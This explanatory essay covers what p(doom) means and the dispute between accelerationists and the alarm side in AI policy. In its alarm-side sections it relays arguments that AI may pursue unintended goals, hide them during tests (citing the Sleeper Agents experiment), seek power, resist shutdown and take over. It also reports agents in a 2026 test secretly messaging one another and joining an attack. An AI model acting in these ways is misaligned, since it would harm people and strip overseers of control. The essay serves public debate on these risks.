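# Acceleration, p(doom) and AI policy: whether catastrophe probabilities help decisions

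## What p(doom) means and how it came to divide the AI debate

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Estimates span nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his early work on neural networks, at 10% to 20%. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen puts his at zero, according to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*. In policy arguments, people often treat a high p(doom) as a sign that someone wants to slow AI down and a low one as a sign that they want to build it quickly.

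### What kind of number it is

A p(doom) is a credence, or degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Someone waiting to hear about a job may say she is 70% sure of getting it. The employer will decide only once, so nobody can repeat the decision a hundred times and count the offers. The 70% is still meaningful because it reflects how surprised she would be by a refusal and affects whether she keeps applying elsewhere.

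Insurers estimate the odds of a car crash by counting past crashes. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer for newcomers, rules out that method for human extinction because it has never happened. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is making a wild guess: "They're just giving you their gut feeling." *VET*, a study of how Americans talk about AI, notes that Hinton himself has given figures of 10%, 20% and even 50% (Morris, 2026). The 50% is his independent impression, which he lowers to 10% to 20% after allowing for other people's opinions.

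People usually get from a credence to a decision by calculating expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is one thousandth of a world population of more than eight billion, so his 0.1% has to mean a tenth of a percentage point. Eight million is an average over futures in which the mathematicians' work either averts an extinction and saves everybody or saves nobody. With stakes this large, even a small change in the probability changes the expected value a great deal.

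In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a disaster catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and humanity can eventually recover. The Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, was catastrophic in this sense. A disaster is existential if it kills everyone or leaves the survivors permanently unable to recover. Grey and Segerie include a totalitarian regime that no one can ever remove, and AI systems that permanently take power away from humans. An AI-assisted cyberattack that wrecked a country's banks would not be existential on this definition, so it would not count toward p(doom).

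### One figure, several events

Not all speakers use that threshold, and many leave out the date. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, complained that the term can mean the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200 years, among other things.

People can mean different things by "doom". Anna might use it to mean that AI has driven humans extinct by 2100, while Ben uses it to mean that humans permanently lose control of their future to AI, at any date. If terrorists use AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone in 2060, that is doom by Anna's definition but not by Ben's, because no AI took control. Only Ben would count a comfortable world that AI systems run from 2130 onwards, if humans can never take the power back. Anna and Ben could both say "10%" and still agree about very little. If Anna adopted Ben's definition, she could raise her figure to 30%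 without changing her mind about anything.

Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want), published several estimates in 2023. He estimated about a 50% chance that humanity will have "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. Lists of p(doom) figures give his as 50%.

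In the debate show episode *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira interviewed Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator who sees a 5% chance that every human body will have been replaced by a silicon one by 2050. Narayanan still puts his p(doom) for the same date at "literally zero". He does not count the replacement of human bodies as doom, though many people would call it the end of humanity.

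The conditions attached to an estimate matter as much as the definition of doom. The computer scientist Geoffrey Irving puts the probability at 50%, but only if somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A person who shares that view and thinks there is a 40% chance that anyone builds such a system this century would put the overall probability of doom by that route at 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. She could truthfully quote either number, but a listener who mistook the 50% for her overall figure would overestimate it by a factor of two and a half.

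### From forum shorthand to front page

The term comes from LessWrong, a web forum whose members, known as rationalists, like to put explicit probabilities on their beliefs. Its first known use is in a May 2009 comment there by Tim Tyler, a programmer. *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité*, in L'Express, fits this account, relaying a New York Times article that credited a Boston programmer in the same year. Tyler asked why people had "so consistently overestimated" p(doom) through history, and one of his guesses was that doom sells. He did not explain the notation, since p(X) was the forum's ordinary way to write the probability of X. L'Express credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on the danger of AI, with popularising the term afterwards. The term stayed an in-joke for more than a decade.

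That changed in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and in May Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks. The same year, the heads of the leading AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Morris notes that some signatories may have meant only that the risk was above zero, possibly over a very long period, but headlines implied that the end might be near. Asking people for their p(doom) became a habit in Silicon Valley and then spread beyond it. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, put hers at 15%.

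In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) presented p(doom) as a term that both critics and optimists used. One of the optimists, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai, conceded that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high" but argued that people would rally to prevent a catastrophe as the danger grew.

The term p(doom) reached the general public in September 2026, when a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). Jan Leike's nearly identical post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million. Coxon's post drew more partly because a senior colleague who was staying at Anthropic backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over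 10%. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford soon called the term "suddenly mainstream" and suggested that people who use it are making up a number.

Axios observes that inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Most people hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety give a 10% chance of a crash just before take-off.

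### The two positions and their nicknames

The acceleration position holds that people should develop AI as fast as possible, with few or no restraints aimed at catastrophic risk. Its best-known text is Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023. He argues that everything good comes from growth, that technology is the only unlimited source of growth, and that more technology can solve any material problem. He names stagnation, fear and overreaching regulators as enemies. An online movement with similar views calls itself "effective accelerationism", or e/acc.

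The alarm position holds that advanced AI may well cause an existential catastrophe, and that governments and companies must slow, stop or place tight conditions on its development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, holds the strongest form of this position and wants an international halt or strict international control. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent system would develop its own goals and could defeat the humans who stood in its way. A person can hold the alarm position with a probability far below Yudkowsky's, which is close to 100%, because a 10% chance of catastrophe is already more risk than almost anyone would accept from an aircraft or a drug.

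Opponents in the debate often call each other "doomers" and "accelerationists", and both labels can mislead. "Doomer" suggests someone who has given up, but few people on the alarmed side have. The journalist Matthew Yglesias argues in *What the AI debate is really about* (2024) that a completely unregulated electricity market would cause unacceptable pollution and death, yet nobody calls the people who want to regulate utilities "electricity doomers". Some people proudly call themselves accelerationists, but Yglesias thinks that only a handful sincerely want machines to supplant humanity, and critics stretch the word to cover anyone who dislikes a particular regulation. People also change how they describe themselves. Prakash Narayanan had e/acc in his profile for a while and then decided that the movement was not for him.

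### People at neither pole

Yglesias's larger claim is that most people who reject talk of doom are not AI enthusiasts but "normalizers", who doubt that superintelligence is coming. They therefore argue about AI as they argued about crypto or social media. Some worry about monopolies, others about biased algorithms, and plenty hope to get rich. The fullest statement of this outlook is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes a similar view. Its two writers have spent their careers defending technology against environmental prophecies of doom, and they are just as sceptical of those about AI. They still want governments to deal with the damage that states and criminals could do with AI tools.

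Other critics think both sides focus on the wrong problems. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and scholars close to it concentrate on existing harms, such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers. They think a debate between utopia and extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting now.

Some developers warn about AI while building it. Amodei has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and he runs one of the companies building the most powerful systems. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20% and also owns an AI company. A scale that runs from "slow down" to "speed up" according to p(doom) puts both men on the side of slowing down, even though they spend money on building AI.

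In 2025, Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* compared three camps in the AI debate: existential-risk advocates, accelerationists and critical scholars. It took one manifesto-like text for each, from MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR respectively, and examined the future each text promotes or warns against, whose interests it puts first, how it places AI in the history of technology, and how much choice it leaves to people. MIRI puts survival first, Andreessen puts abundance first, and DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse a harmful system even when it works. One text per camp is a small sample, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call the result a snapshot. Their claim that all three camps treat the course of AI as fixed is also hard to reconcile with the texts. MIRI's demand for a halt makes sense only if people can still change course, and DAIR, as they read it, regards AI as something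 people can reshape or reject.

Morris's scheme explains more. She sorts public talk about AI by valence (whether AI is good or bad), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (how fast it will improve, spread and have effects), and uses these to identify four common narratives.

| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Some of the voices Morris cites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | positive | strong | fast | Andreessen, Altman, Amodei |
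| Doom | negative | strong | fast | Yudkowsky, Hinton; Altman and Amodei as signatories in 2023 |
| Denial | negative | weak | slow | the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna |
| Normalcy | neutral to positive | moderate | slow | Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor |

Hype and Doom differ in only one column of the table. Both groups agree that AI is powerful and moving fast, which the other two groups dispute, so it is less surprising that Altman and Amodei appear in both rows. The table also shows that a low p(doom) reveals little about a person's other views. Andreessen gives zero and believes that AI will transform the world for the better, but someone who thinks AI barely works could give the same number and share none of his goals.

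The scheme has its own slant. Morris faults Doom narratives for making the public overrate "extremely low-probability events", but the dispute is about whether the probability is low. She also classifies what people say in the American media, which can be cruder than what they believe.

Her trajectory column combines how fast AI improves, how fast people and institutions adopt it, and how fast it affects society. A powerful system could exist for years before most firms or countries made much use of it. Does the case for acceleration, or the case for alarm, depend on AI reaching every sector and country at about the same pace? If Hinton is right that all p(doom) figures are guesses, can anyone know the probability well enough to rely on it? When a legislator hears 10% from one expert and 99.99% from another, does either figure improve her decision?

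## The case for building AI as fast as possible

People who want AI built quickly rely on at least five arguments, and a person can accept one without the others. Some of these arguments fail if AI has a serious chance of killing everyone, while others would hold even if the chance were 20%.

### Growth and intelligence as ends in themselves

In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism (e/acc), as *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis recounts. Jezos was the physicist Guillaume Verdon. That July, he and another pseudonymous writer explained their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022).

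Jezos and bayeslord start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation". A living thing takes in useful energy, such as sunlight or food, and gives it off as heat, which raises the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of its surroundings. They take England to have shown that the universe favours arrangements of matter that do this faster. Life is one such arrangement, and intelligence helps life find more energy. They extend the pattern to companies and states, and describe capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources to where they are most useful. They conclude that e/acc should follow the "will of the universe" and speed up this process.

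Critics attack that last step. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed that writers move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining how. Someone could accept all of the physics and still ask why she should help. The LessWrong post *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that nature also tended towards infant death, and nobody thinks we should have respected that. If the universe compelled growth, people would have no choice about it, and growth would not need a movement to promote it.

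The same writer doubts that the physics supports e/acc in the first place. England builds on a 1999 result by G. E. Crooks, which implies that a process producing an amount of entropy ΔS is e^ΔS times as likely to run forwards as backwards (with ΔS in suitable units). This is why friction slows a billiard ball and never speeds it up. England then compares the chances that a system ends up in one of two states. Four things affect the answer:

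- how close each state is to thermal equilibrium
- how easily the process could reverse
- how much energy it dissipates on average
- how much that dissipation varies from one path to another

E/acc uses only the average dissipation, and the other three can outweigh it. Mercury receives and dissipates about as much solar energy in total as Earth does, but it has no life. England's derivation also assumes that an outside source of energy does work on the system, and we know of no such source for the universe as a whole.

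Jezos and bayeslord could drop the argument from physics and state their values openly. They want more intelligence and consciousness in the universe, whether or not it is biological. Jezos calls himself a post-humanist, and both expect people to come to see attachment to the human form as we now see the belief that the sun goes round the Earth. If they added these values as a premise, their argument would no longer jump from "is" to "ought", but few people would accept that premise. It also changes what counts as doom, because someone who would welcome conscious machines as humanity's successors may not mind a high probability of human extinction. She would still have to worry that the machines might not be conscious. Jezos and bayeslord dismiss this worry because they think unconscious intelligences would lose out in evolution, but they offer no evidence for that.

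Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, argues that intelligence improves people's lives. He cites research linking it to health, income and long life, and credits it with raising living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. He expects AI to give every child a tutor and every scientist an assistant. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay, objects that Andreessen lists the successes of human intelligence and leaves out the weapons it produced. The gains have far exceeded the losses so far, as Andreessen could reply, but a record of recoverable harms is weak evidence about a technology that might cause an unrecoverable one.

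This version of the argument depends on people surviving to enjoy the benefits, so Andreessen has to address extinction. He calls the fear of it a "category error". He argues that AI is code that people own and control, and that it has no goals because it is not alive. But a chess program is not alive either, and it still chooses moves that help it win. Jacobs also objects that Andreessen promises "infinitely compassionate" AI early in the essay and then insists that it is only mathematics. Jacobs himself sees no plausible way for AI to kill us all, but he thinks Andreessen has not given a reason to dismiss the fear.

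### Delay costs lives

If AI will cure diseases, some people will die each year it is delayed who would otherwise have lived. In his manifesto of October 2023, Andreessen called such deaths "a form of murder". 404 Media quoted that line and accused him of fighting a strawman. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI might end.

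Andreessen can fairly answer the question about medicine by pointing out that medical researchers also use the most capable general-purpose systems, which MIRI and its allies want to halt. A halt would probably delay some treatments, though nobody knows how many.

The question about the lives AI might end is harder for him. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean six million more deaths. Extinction would kill more than eight billion people. By the expected-value reasoning Gowers uses, the delay is justified if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 0.075 percentage points, even if we ignore everyone not yet born.

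The calculation depends on how much the delay would lower p(doom), and p(doom) itself matters only because it limits that reduction. Someone with a p(doom) of 50% who thinks a pause would achieve nothing should agree with Andreessen, but someone at 1% who thinks an extra year of safety research would halve the risk should disagree, because cutting the risk by half a percentage point would save about 40 million lives in expectation. Andreessen's argument therefore holds if catastrophe is extremely unlikely or if delay would not help prevent it.

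### Many AIs will keep one another in check

Prakash Narayanan, the commentator who puts his p(doom) at zero, accepts much of what worried people believe about the technology. He expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, within a year. But he told Shapira that AI is a "multiplayer game" in which no single system can take control of the future, because it has to operate in a market where somebody must pay for every data centre. He also argues that construction is slow however clever the system is, and compares the usual story of a runaway AI to a perpetual motion machine.

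Jezos and bayeslord base their theory of why competition works on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. As they summarise it, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They infer that a society adapts faster when it runs many different experiments at once. Regulators work from crude models of the economy, and their mistakes affect everyone. If ten companies each try their own way of managing hospital records with AI and two fail badly, the hospitals using those two can switch to one of the other eight.

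That only works if someone survives the mistake. If one company's AI helps create a pathogen that kills everyone, the other nine cannot learn from it. Andreessen's manifesto describes markets as a "techno-capital machine" that spirals continuously upward, and Fortune objected that he had ignored centuries of market crashes. The crashes help his case a little, since economies recovered from them, but nobody would recover from extinction. The argument from competition therefore holds only if an unrecoverable failure is very unlikely.

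Competition can also leave outsiders unprotected. Rival factories can keep each other's prices down while all of them poison a river that villagers downstream rely on. If AI systems become much more capable than people, humans could end up in the villagers' position. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) accuses effective accelerationists of "blind faith in markets" and of neglecting social innovation. O'Neill and colleagues criticize economic growth in general, but one can accept their point about markets without sharing that view.

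AI systems might also cooperate with each other instead of competing. In July 2026 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. The incident shows that having many agents is not enough to make them restrain one another, but these agents all belonged to one company, so it does not show how rival companies' systems would behave.

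Narayanan's best reply is that humans control the money, so while they own the data centres and pay the electricity bills, they can cut off a system that misbehaves. This protection weakens as people let AI systems earn money and manage budgets. It also supports a low p(doom) rather than zero. No evidence can change the estimate of someone who starts at exactly 0%, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and zero times anything is zero. Narayanan is less certain than his headline figure suggests. When Shapira first asked, he answered "probably 0%" and then allowed "maybe 5% on the high end".

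### A rival state will build it anyway

If the United States slowed down, China might carry on, take the lead and gain a large military and economic advantage. Andreessen thinks the Chinese Communist Party would use AI to control its population and would spread that model abroad, so he wants the West to win. The argument has three premises: the rival will not stop, the leader gains a great deal, and the rival's lead would be worse than one's own country's.

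The rival-state argument can persuade someone with a high p(doom). Imagine a senator who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if America and a rival country both race, 9% if only America stops, and 3% if both stop. Stopping alone would lower the risk by one percentage point and America would lose its lead, so she might well refuse. But she should strongly favor a treaty under which both stop, because it would lower the risk by seven points. The rival-state argument is therefore much stronger against a unilateral pause than against a joint one, such as the international halt MIRI asks for.

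Critics reply that a superintelligence that escaped human control would kill Americans whether it was built in California or Beijing. The race can also become self-fulfilling, since each government cites the other's progress as a reason to hurry. Accelerationists answer that a treaty would be hard to verify, because a government can hide a software project more easily than a missile silo. This is a real difficulty, but training the largest models takes huge numbers of chips and enormous data centres, which are much harder to hide. The strength of the rival-state argument against a joint pause depends more on whether inspectors could detect cheating than on anyone's p(doom).

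### Restraint concentrates power

In a June 2022 post preserved by Know Your Meme, Jezos complained about "technocrats and authoritarians" who wanted to be the gatekeepers of AI. Andreessen develops the complaint by comparing AI regulation to alcohol prohibition in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, while bootleggers profited because it removed their legal competitors. He argues that sincere campaigners in AI will provide cover for chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and from open-source models, which anyone can download. As a precedent, he cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. The banks that had been "too big to fail" then grew even larger.

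None of this is evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Andreessen concedes this when he says bootleggers win even when the Baptists are right. He also stretches the label "bootlegger" to cover people who earn a salary studying AI risks. Jacobs followed one of Andreessen's links and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI and some causes for concern.

A lack of rules can concentrate power too, because few companies can afford to build the largest systems. Andreessen replies that sellers want as many customers as possible. Elon Musk used the profits from an expensive sports car to develop cheaper cars, and companies already offer powerful chatbots for free. Eventually, Andreessen says, "everyone gets the thing". Even if he is right about that and about how quickly it happens, using a chatbot gives people no control over what its owner builds next.

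The argument about concentrated power does not depend on a low p(doom). Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely can still worry that a licensing system would entrench three companies, and can ask for rules that exempt small developers. But if she thinks the probability is high enough, she may accept concentrated power to reduce the risk of extinction.

### No limits, or fewer rules

Very few people want no limits on AI. Jezos came close when he told opponents to "unleash the beast, or get out of the way". Andreessen is more moderate than his manifesto sounds. In his June essay, he agrees that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, and that any platform for speech will have some restrictions.

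Narayanan thought the e/acc label meant only that AI should arrive sooner, and he dropped it after reading Nick Land, a philosopher who inspired the movement. He still wants faster progress, but he disliked the movement's enthusiasm for replacing humans and the fascist politics he saw attached to it. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, Marcus also calls himself a techno-optimist. He has founded two AI companies, and he thinks optimists should work on the risks instead of treating people who mention them as enemies. Some enthusiasts for growth expect a slow start. *The pause before the gale*, for example, predicts that AI will spread gradually through offices before the large gains come.

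Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a programme based on this middle ground in *My techno-optimism*. He agrees with Andreessen that delaying technology does great harm, but he thinks AI is fundamentally different from other technologies and deserves unusual care. He calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. It would speed up technologies that protect people ahead of those that help attackers. Better air filters and faster vaccine development would make an engineered pandemic less deadly, and more secure software would make cyberattacks harder.

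D/acc makes sense across a wide range of probabilities, because the filters would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone. Its weak point is that many tools help both defenders and attackers. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps the engineer who wants to fix them and the thief who wants to exploit them. Filters and vaccines would also do little against a superintelligence that could attack in some other way.

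### How the arguments reached Washington

Andreessen already had political access when he published his manifesto. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to him, and that Andreessen was due to speak at Schumer's next forum on AI. The larger change came when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and, on his first day, revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety.

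Vice-President JD Vance explained the new approach at a summit in Paris that February. He told other governments that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He also said that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Andreessen had made the same argument about "bootleggers", who support regulation because they profit from it, but Vance left out the "Baptists", who sincerely believe it is needed.

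In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which proposed fewer rules for AI, with some limits on the most dangerous uses. The administration told federal agencies to look for rules that hold AI back and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding some kinds of funding. It also called for government testing of the most advanced models for national-security risks, and for more research into how AI systems work and how to control them.

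A legislator who raised her p(doom) from 1% to 20% could still fear losing to China and still be suspicious of incumbents. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for the industry to pace its progress. Trump responded that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported.

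## The case that AI may end humanity

The argument for alarm has four steps: AI surpasses humans, training fails to give it the goals its makers intended, almost any other goal gives it a reason to gain power and resist correction, and people lose the ability to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares made this case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which became a bestseller (Singal, *Will AI Kill You?*). MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* is a shorter version.

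### AI surpasses humans

MIRI thinks AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. The birth canal limited the size of human brains, but engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. AI systems could also help design their successors, so each improvement might speed up the next.

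MIRI's main precedent is the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from losing every match against the weakest professionals to winning every match against the strongest. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and surpassed every human player in three days.

MIRI exaggerates when it says that AI vastly outstrips people almost as soon as it can do a task at all. AI progressed unusually quickly at Go. Chess programs could play full games in the 1950s, but none beat the world champion in a match until 1997. If AI stayed near human level for several years, researchers could study it and use it to help with safety work, but even a slow rise would eventually take AI past human ability.

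The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that the phrase "past human ability" means much. In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20%, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined and argued in an open letter that people who worry about AI treat intelligence as a single quantity of power and extrapolate it from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

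Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, even though the word is hard to define. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found something similar in rats and primates. He also cited Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' test scores. If intelligence were a bundle of unrelated skills, a model that was better at translation would not also tend to be better at programming.

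Alexander compares Pinker's argument to a 2017 parody "proving" that machines could never be larger than humans. The parody argued that size has many dimensions, and that a snake, for example, can be longer than a person but much thinner. A cruise ship is still bigger than a person, even though size has many dimensions.

Alexander also has a better record than Pinker on predicting what language models can do. In 2022 Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. By Alexander's account, Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures, but GPT-4 overcame them. Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated language models, according to IT之家's Chinese news report on his letter, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*.

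The 80% figure shows that abilities have risen together so far, but not how far they will rise. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but he is right that nobody has given a good reason to expect that just below human level. Pinker's point about experiments is stronger. However clever an AI is, it may have to wait for a trial to learn a new drug's side effects. That limits how quickly it could turn intelligence into power, so Pinker's point matters most at the last step of the argument.

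### Training gives AI the wrong goals

MIRI uses "goal" to mean only that a system keeps steering events towards some outcome, whatever gets in the way. Stockfish, the leading chess program, has a goal in this sense because it changes its plans when its opponent blocks them but keeps playing to win. MIRI expects superintelligence to behave like this because companies want AI that can finish long projects, which requires it to keep working around obstacles.

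Developers cannot write a goal directly into a modern AI system. They use an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody fully understands the result. Even if developers chose a goal that would be safe for a system far smarter than they are to pursue, they would still have to get the system to adopt it. MIRI considers this problem more fundamental than choosing a safe goal.

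MIRI's favourite analogy for AI training is evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but humans did not end up caring mainly about doing so. We like sugar and fat, which were good guides to nutrition until we invented junk food. MIRI expects training to likewise leave AI pursuing stand-ins for what its developers wanted, and those stand-ins to fail as AI becomes more capable.

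Some researchers think this worry is out of date. In a 2023 debate recorded in Shapira's *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, the machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope argued that alignment had been "basically solved". Chatbots usually follow people's requests, including the parts people leave unsaid. Evolution is also a weak analogy for AI training, because it could only select genes, while developers adjust the network itself and can check its behaviour on millions of examples. MIRI concedes that modern training is much less random than natural selection.

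MIRI replies that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of what an AI would do with real power. Watching a politician play a board game would not show whether he would abuse high office, especially if he knew he was being watched. A superintelligence with bad goals would have a reason to behave well until it could get away with behaving badly. Its goals might then become clear only when it could already kill everyone.

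That reply is not enough on its own, because people often rely on tests that differ from real use. Doctors give a drug to millions of patients after a trial on a few thousand, and the results usually carry over. But a drug cannot recognise a trial and change its effects. MIRI cites "Sleeper Agents", a January 2024 experiment in which an Anthropic model concealed secret instructions during evaluations. The researchers had planted those instructions, so the experiment shows that a model can hide an aim, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

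OpenAI provided better evidence for MIRI's view in July 2023, when it said its methods would not work on superintelligence because people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. This supports the claim that nobody has a dependable method, but not MIRI's stronger claim that the odds of success within a decade are "extraordinarily low", since a method can work even if nobody can guarantee it beforehand.

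### Most goals reward gaining power

Suppose a company tells an AI to cure a disease. The AI cannot do that if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal, and it will probably do better with more money and computers. The same would be true if the company had asked it to prove theorems or make paperclips. Very different final goals therefore give a system reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, including survival and control of resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

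Pinker has mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* replied that he had missed the argument, which does not depend on lust or hatred. The chess program Stockfish feels neither, but it captures its opponent's pieces because that helps it win.

Pinker's stronger objection in his letter was that the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, pursues a single goal like a maniac. An AI that has to book a flight by noon for under $400 gains almost nothing from seizing a power station. In their review of the argument, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini say that dangerous power-seeking is likely only under certain conditions. Developers could try to avoid those conditions by giving AI modest tasks, spending limits and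 a standing instruction to accept shutdown.

MIRI would answer that customers want AI to take on open-ended work, and that training would also have to instil a willingness to accept shutdown. The argument about power therefore depends heavily on the one about training. AI's reasons to seek power matter much less if developers can reliably make it respect limits, but otherwise it may not have the limits they intended.

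In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post named after the book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson is unsure whether another assumption, the orthogonality thesis, holds in practice. The thesis says that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. He compares it to believing that a PhD makes nobody less likely to become a Nazi. If understanding the world tended to improve a mind's values, a superintelligence might turn out kinder than its makers. Aaronson still thinks governments should be much more cautious.

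### People can no longer intervene

MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. They could invent weapons their opponents had never imagined and would win as a modern army would defeat an eleventh-century one. They could also prepare several plans at once in secret, and only one would have to succeed. An AI would not need to want people dead to kill them. If it covered the planet with machinery, the waste heat alone could make Earth uninhabitable.

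Some optimists hope AI would keep humans around as trading partners. Economists have long known that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade. For example, a lawyer who types faster than her secretary can still profit from hiring him. MIRI replies that this fails when the stronger party gains more by taking what the weaker one has. After people invented the car, they turned many horses into glue instead of continuing to trade with them.

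Aaronson is skeptical of the book's scenario in which an AI builds robot factories and then releases tiny self-replicating machines that consume the Earth's surface within hours or days. He suspects that practical bottlenecks would get in the way, and Pinker's point about experiments supports him. MIRI partly agrees, noting that a car that went a hundred times faster would not let you do your shopping a hundred times faster. It expects AI to work like space probe designers, who plan carefully and run cheap simulations because real launches are so expensive. But a simulation is only as good as the knowledge that goes into it, so the fastest takeover scenarios look doubtful.

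A slower takeover would give people more time to notice, but they might still fail to act. Companies could hand control of budgets, factories and power grids to AI one at a time because it managed them better. By the time anyone wanted control back, shutting down the AI might also cut off the food supply. This could happen without exotic weapons, but only if people kept trusting AI as they gave it more control.

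Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* objects that the story becomes more plausible if "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity". An AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a universal vaccine. This is a good reason not to ban every capable system, but it doesn't answer MIRI's argument, because an AI with the wrong goals might not make the vaccine when asked. Defence can also be harder than attack, since a vaccine has to reach billions of people while a virus spreads by itself.

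The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, considers the book strongest on this last step, the claim that a superintelligence could kill us. The reviewer wanted a fuller defence of other premises, including the idea that any worthwhile plan to stop superintelligence is worth carrying out now.

### A chain of assumptions

Pinker complained that people worried about AI stack up "one dubious assumption after another", in remarks reproduced by Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has estimated the probabilities in a similar chain.

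MIRI replies that nobody needs to know which wrong goal an AI would have, or which weapon it would use, if most of the possibilities lead to the same fatal outcome. Uncertainty about these details doesn't make the chance of survival 50%, just as not knowing the winning lottery numbers doesn't give you a 50% chance of winning.

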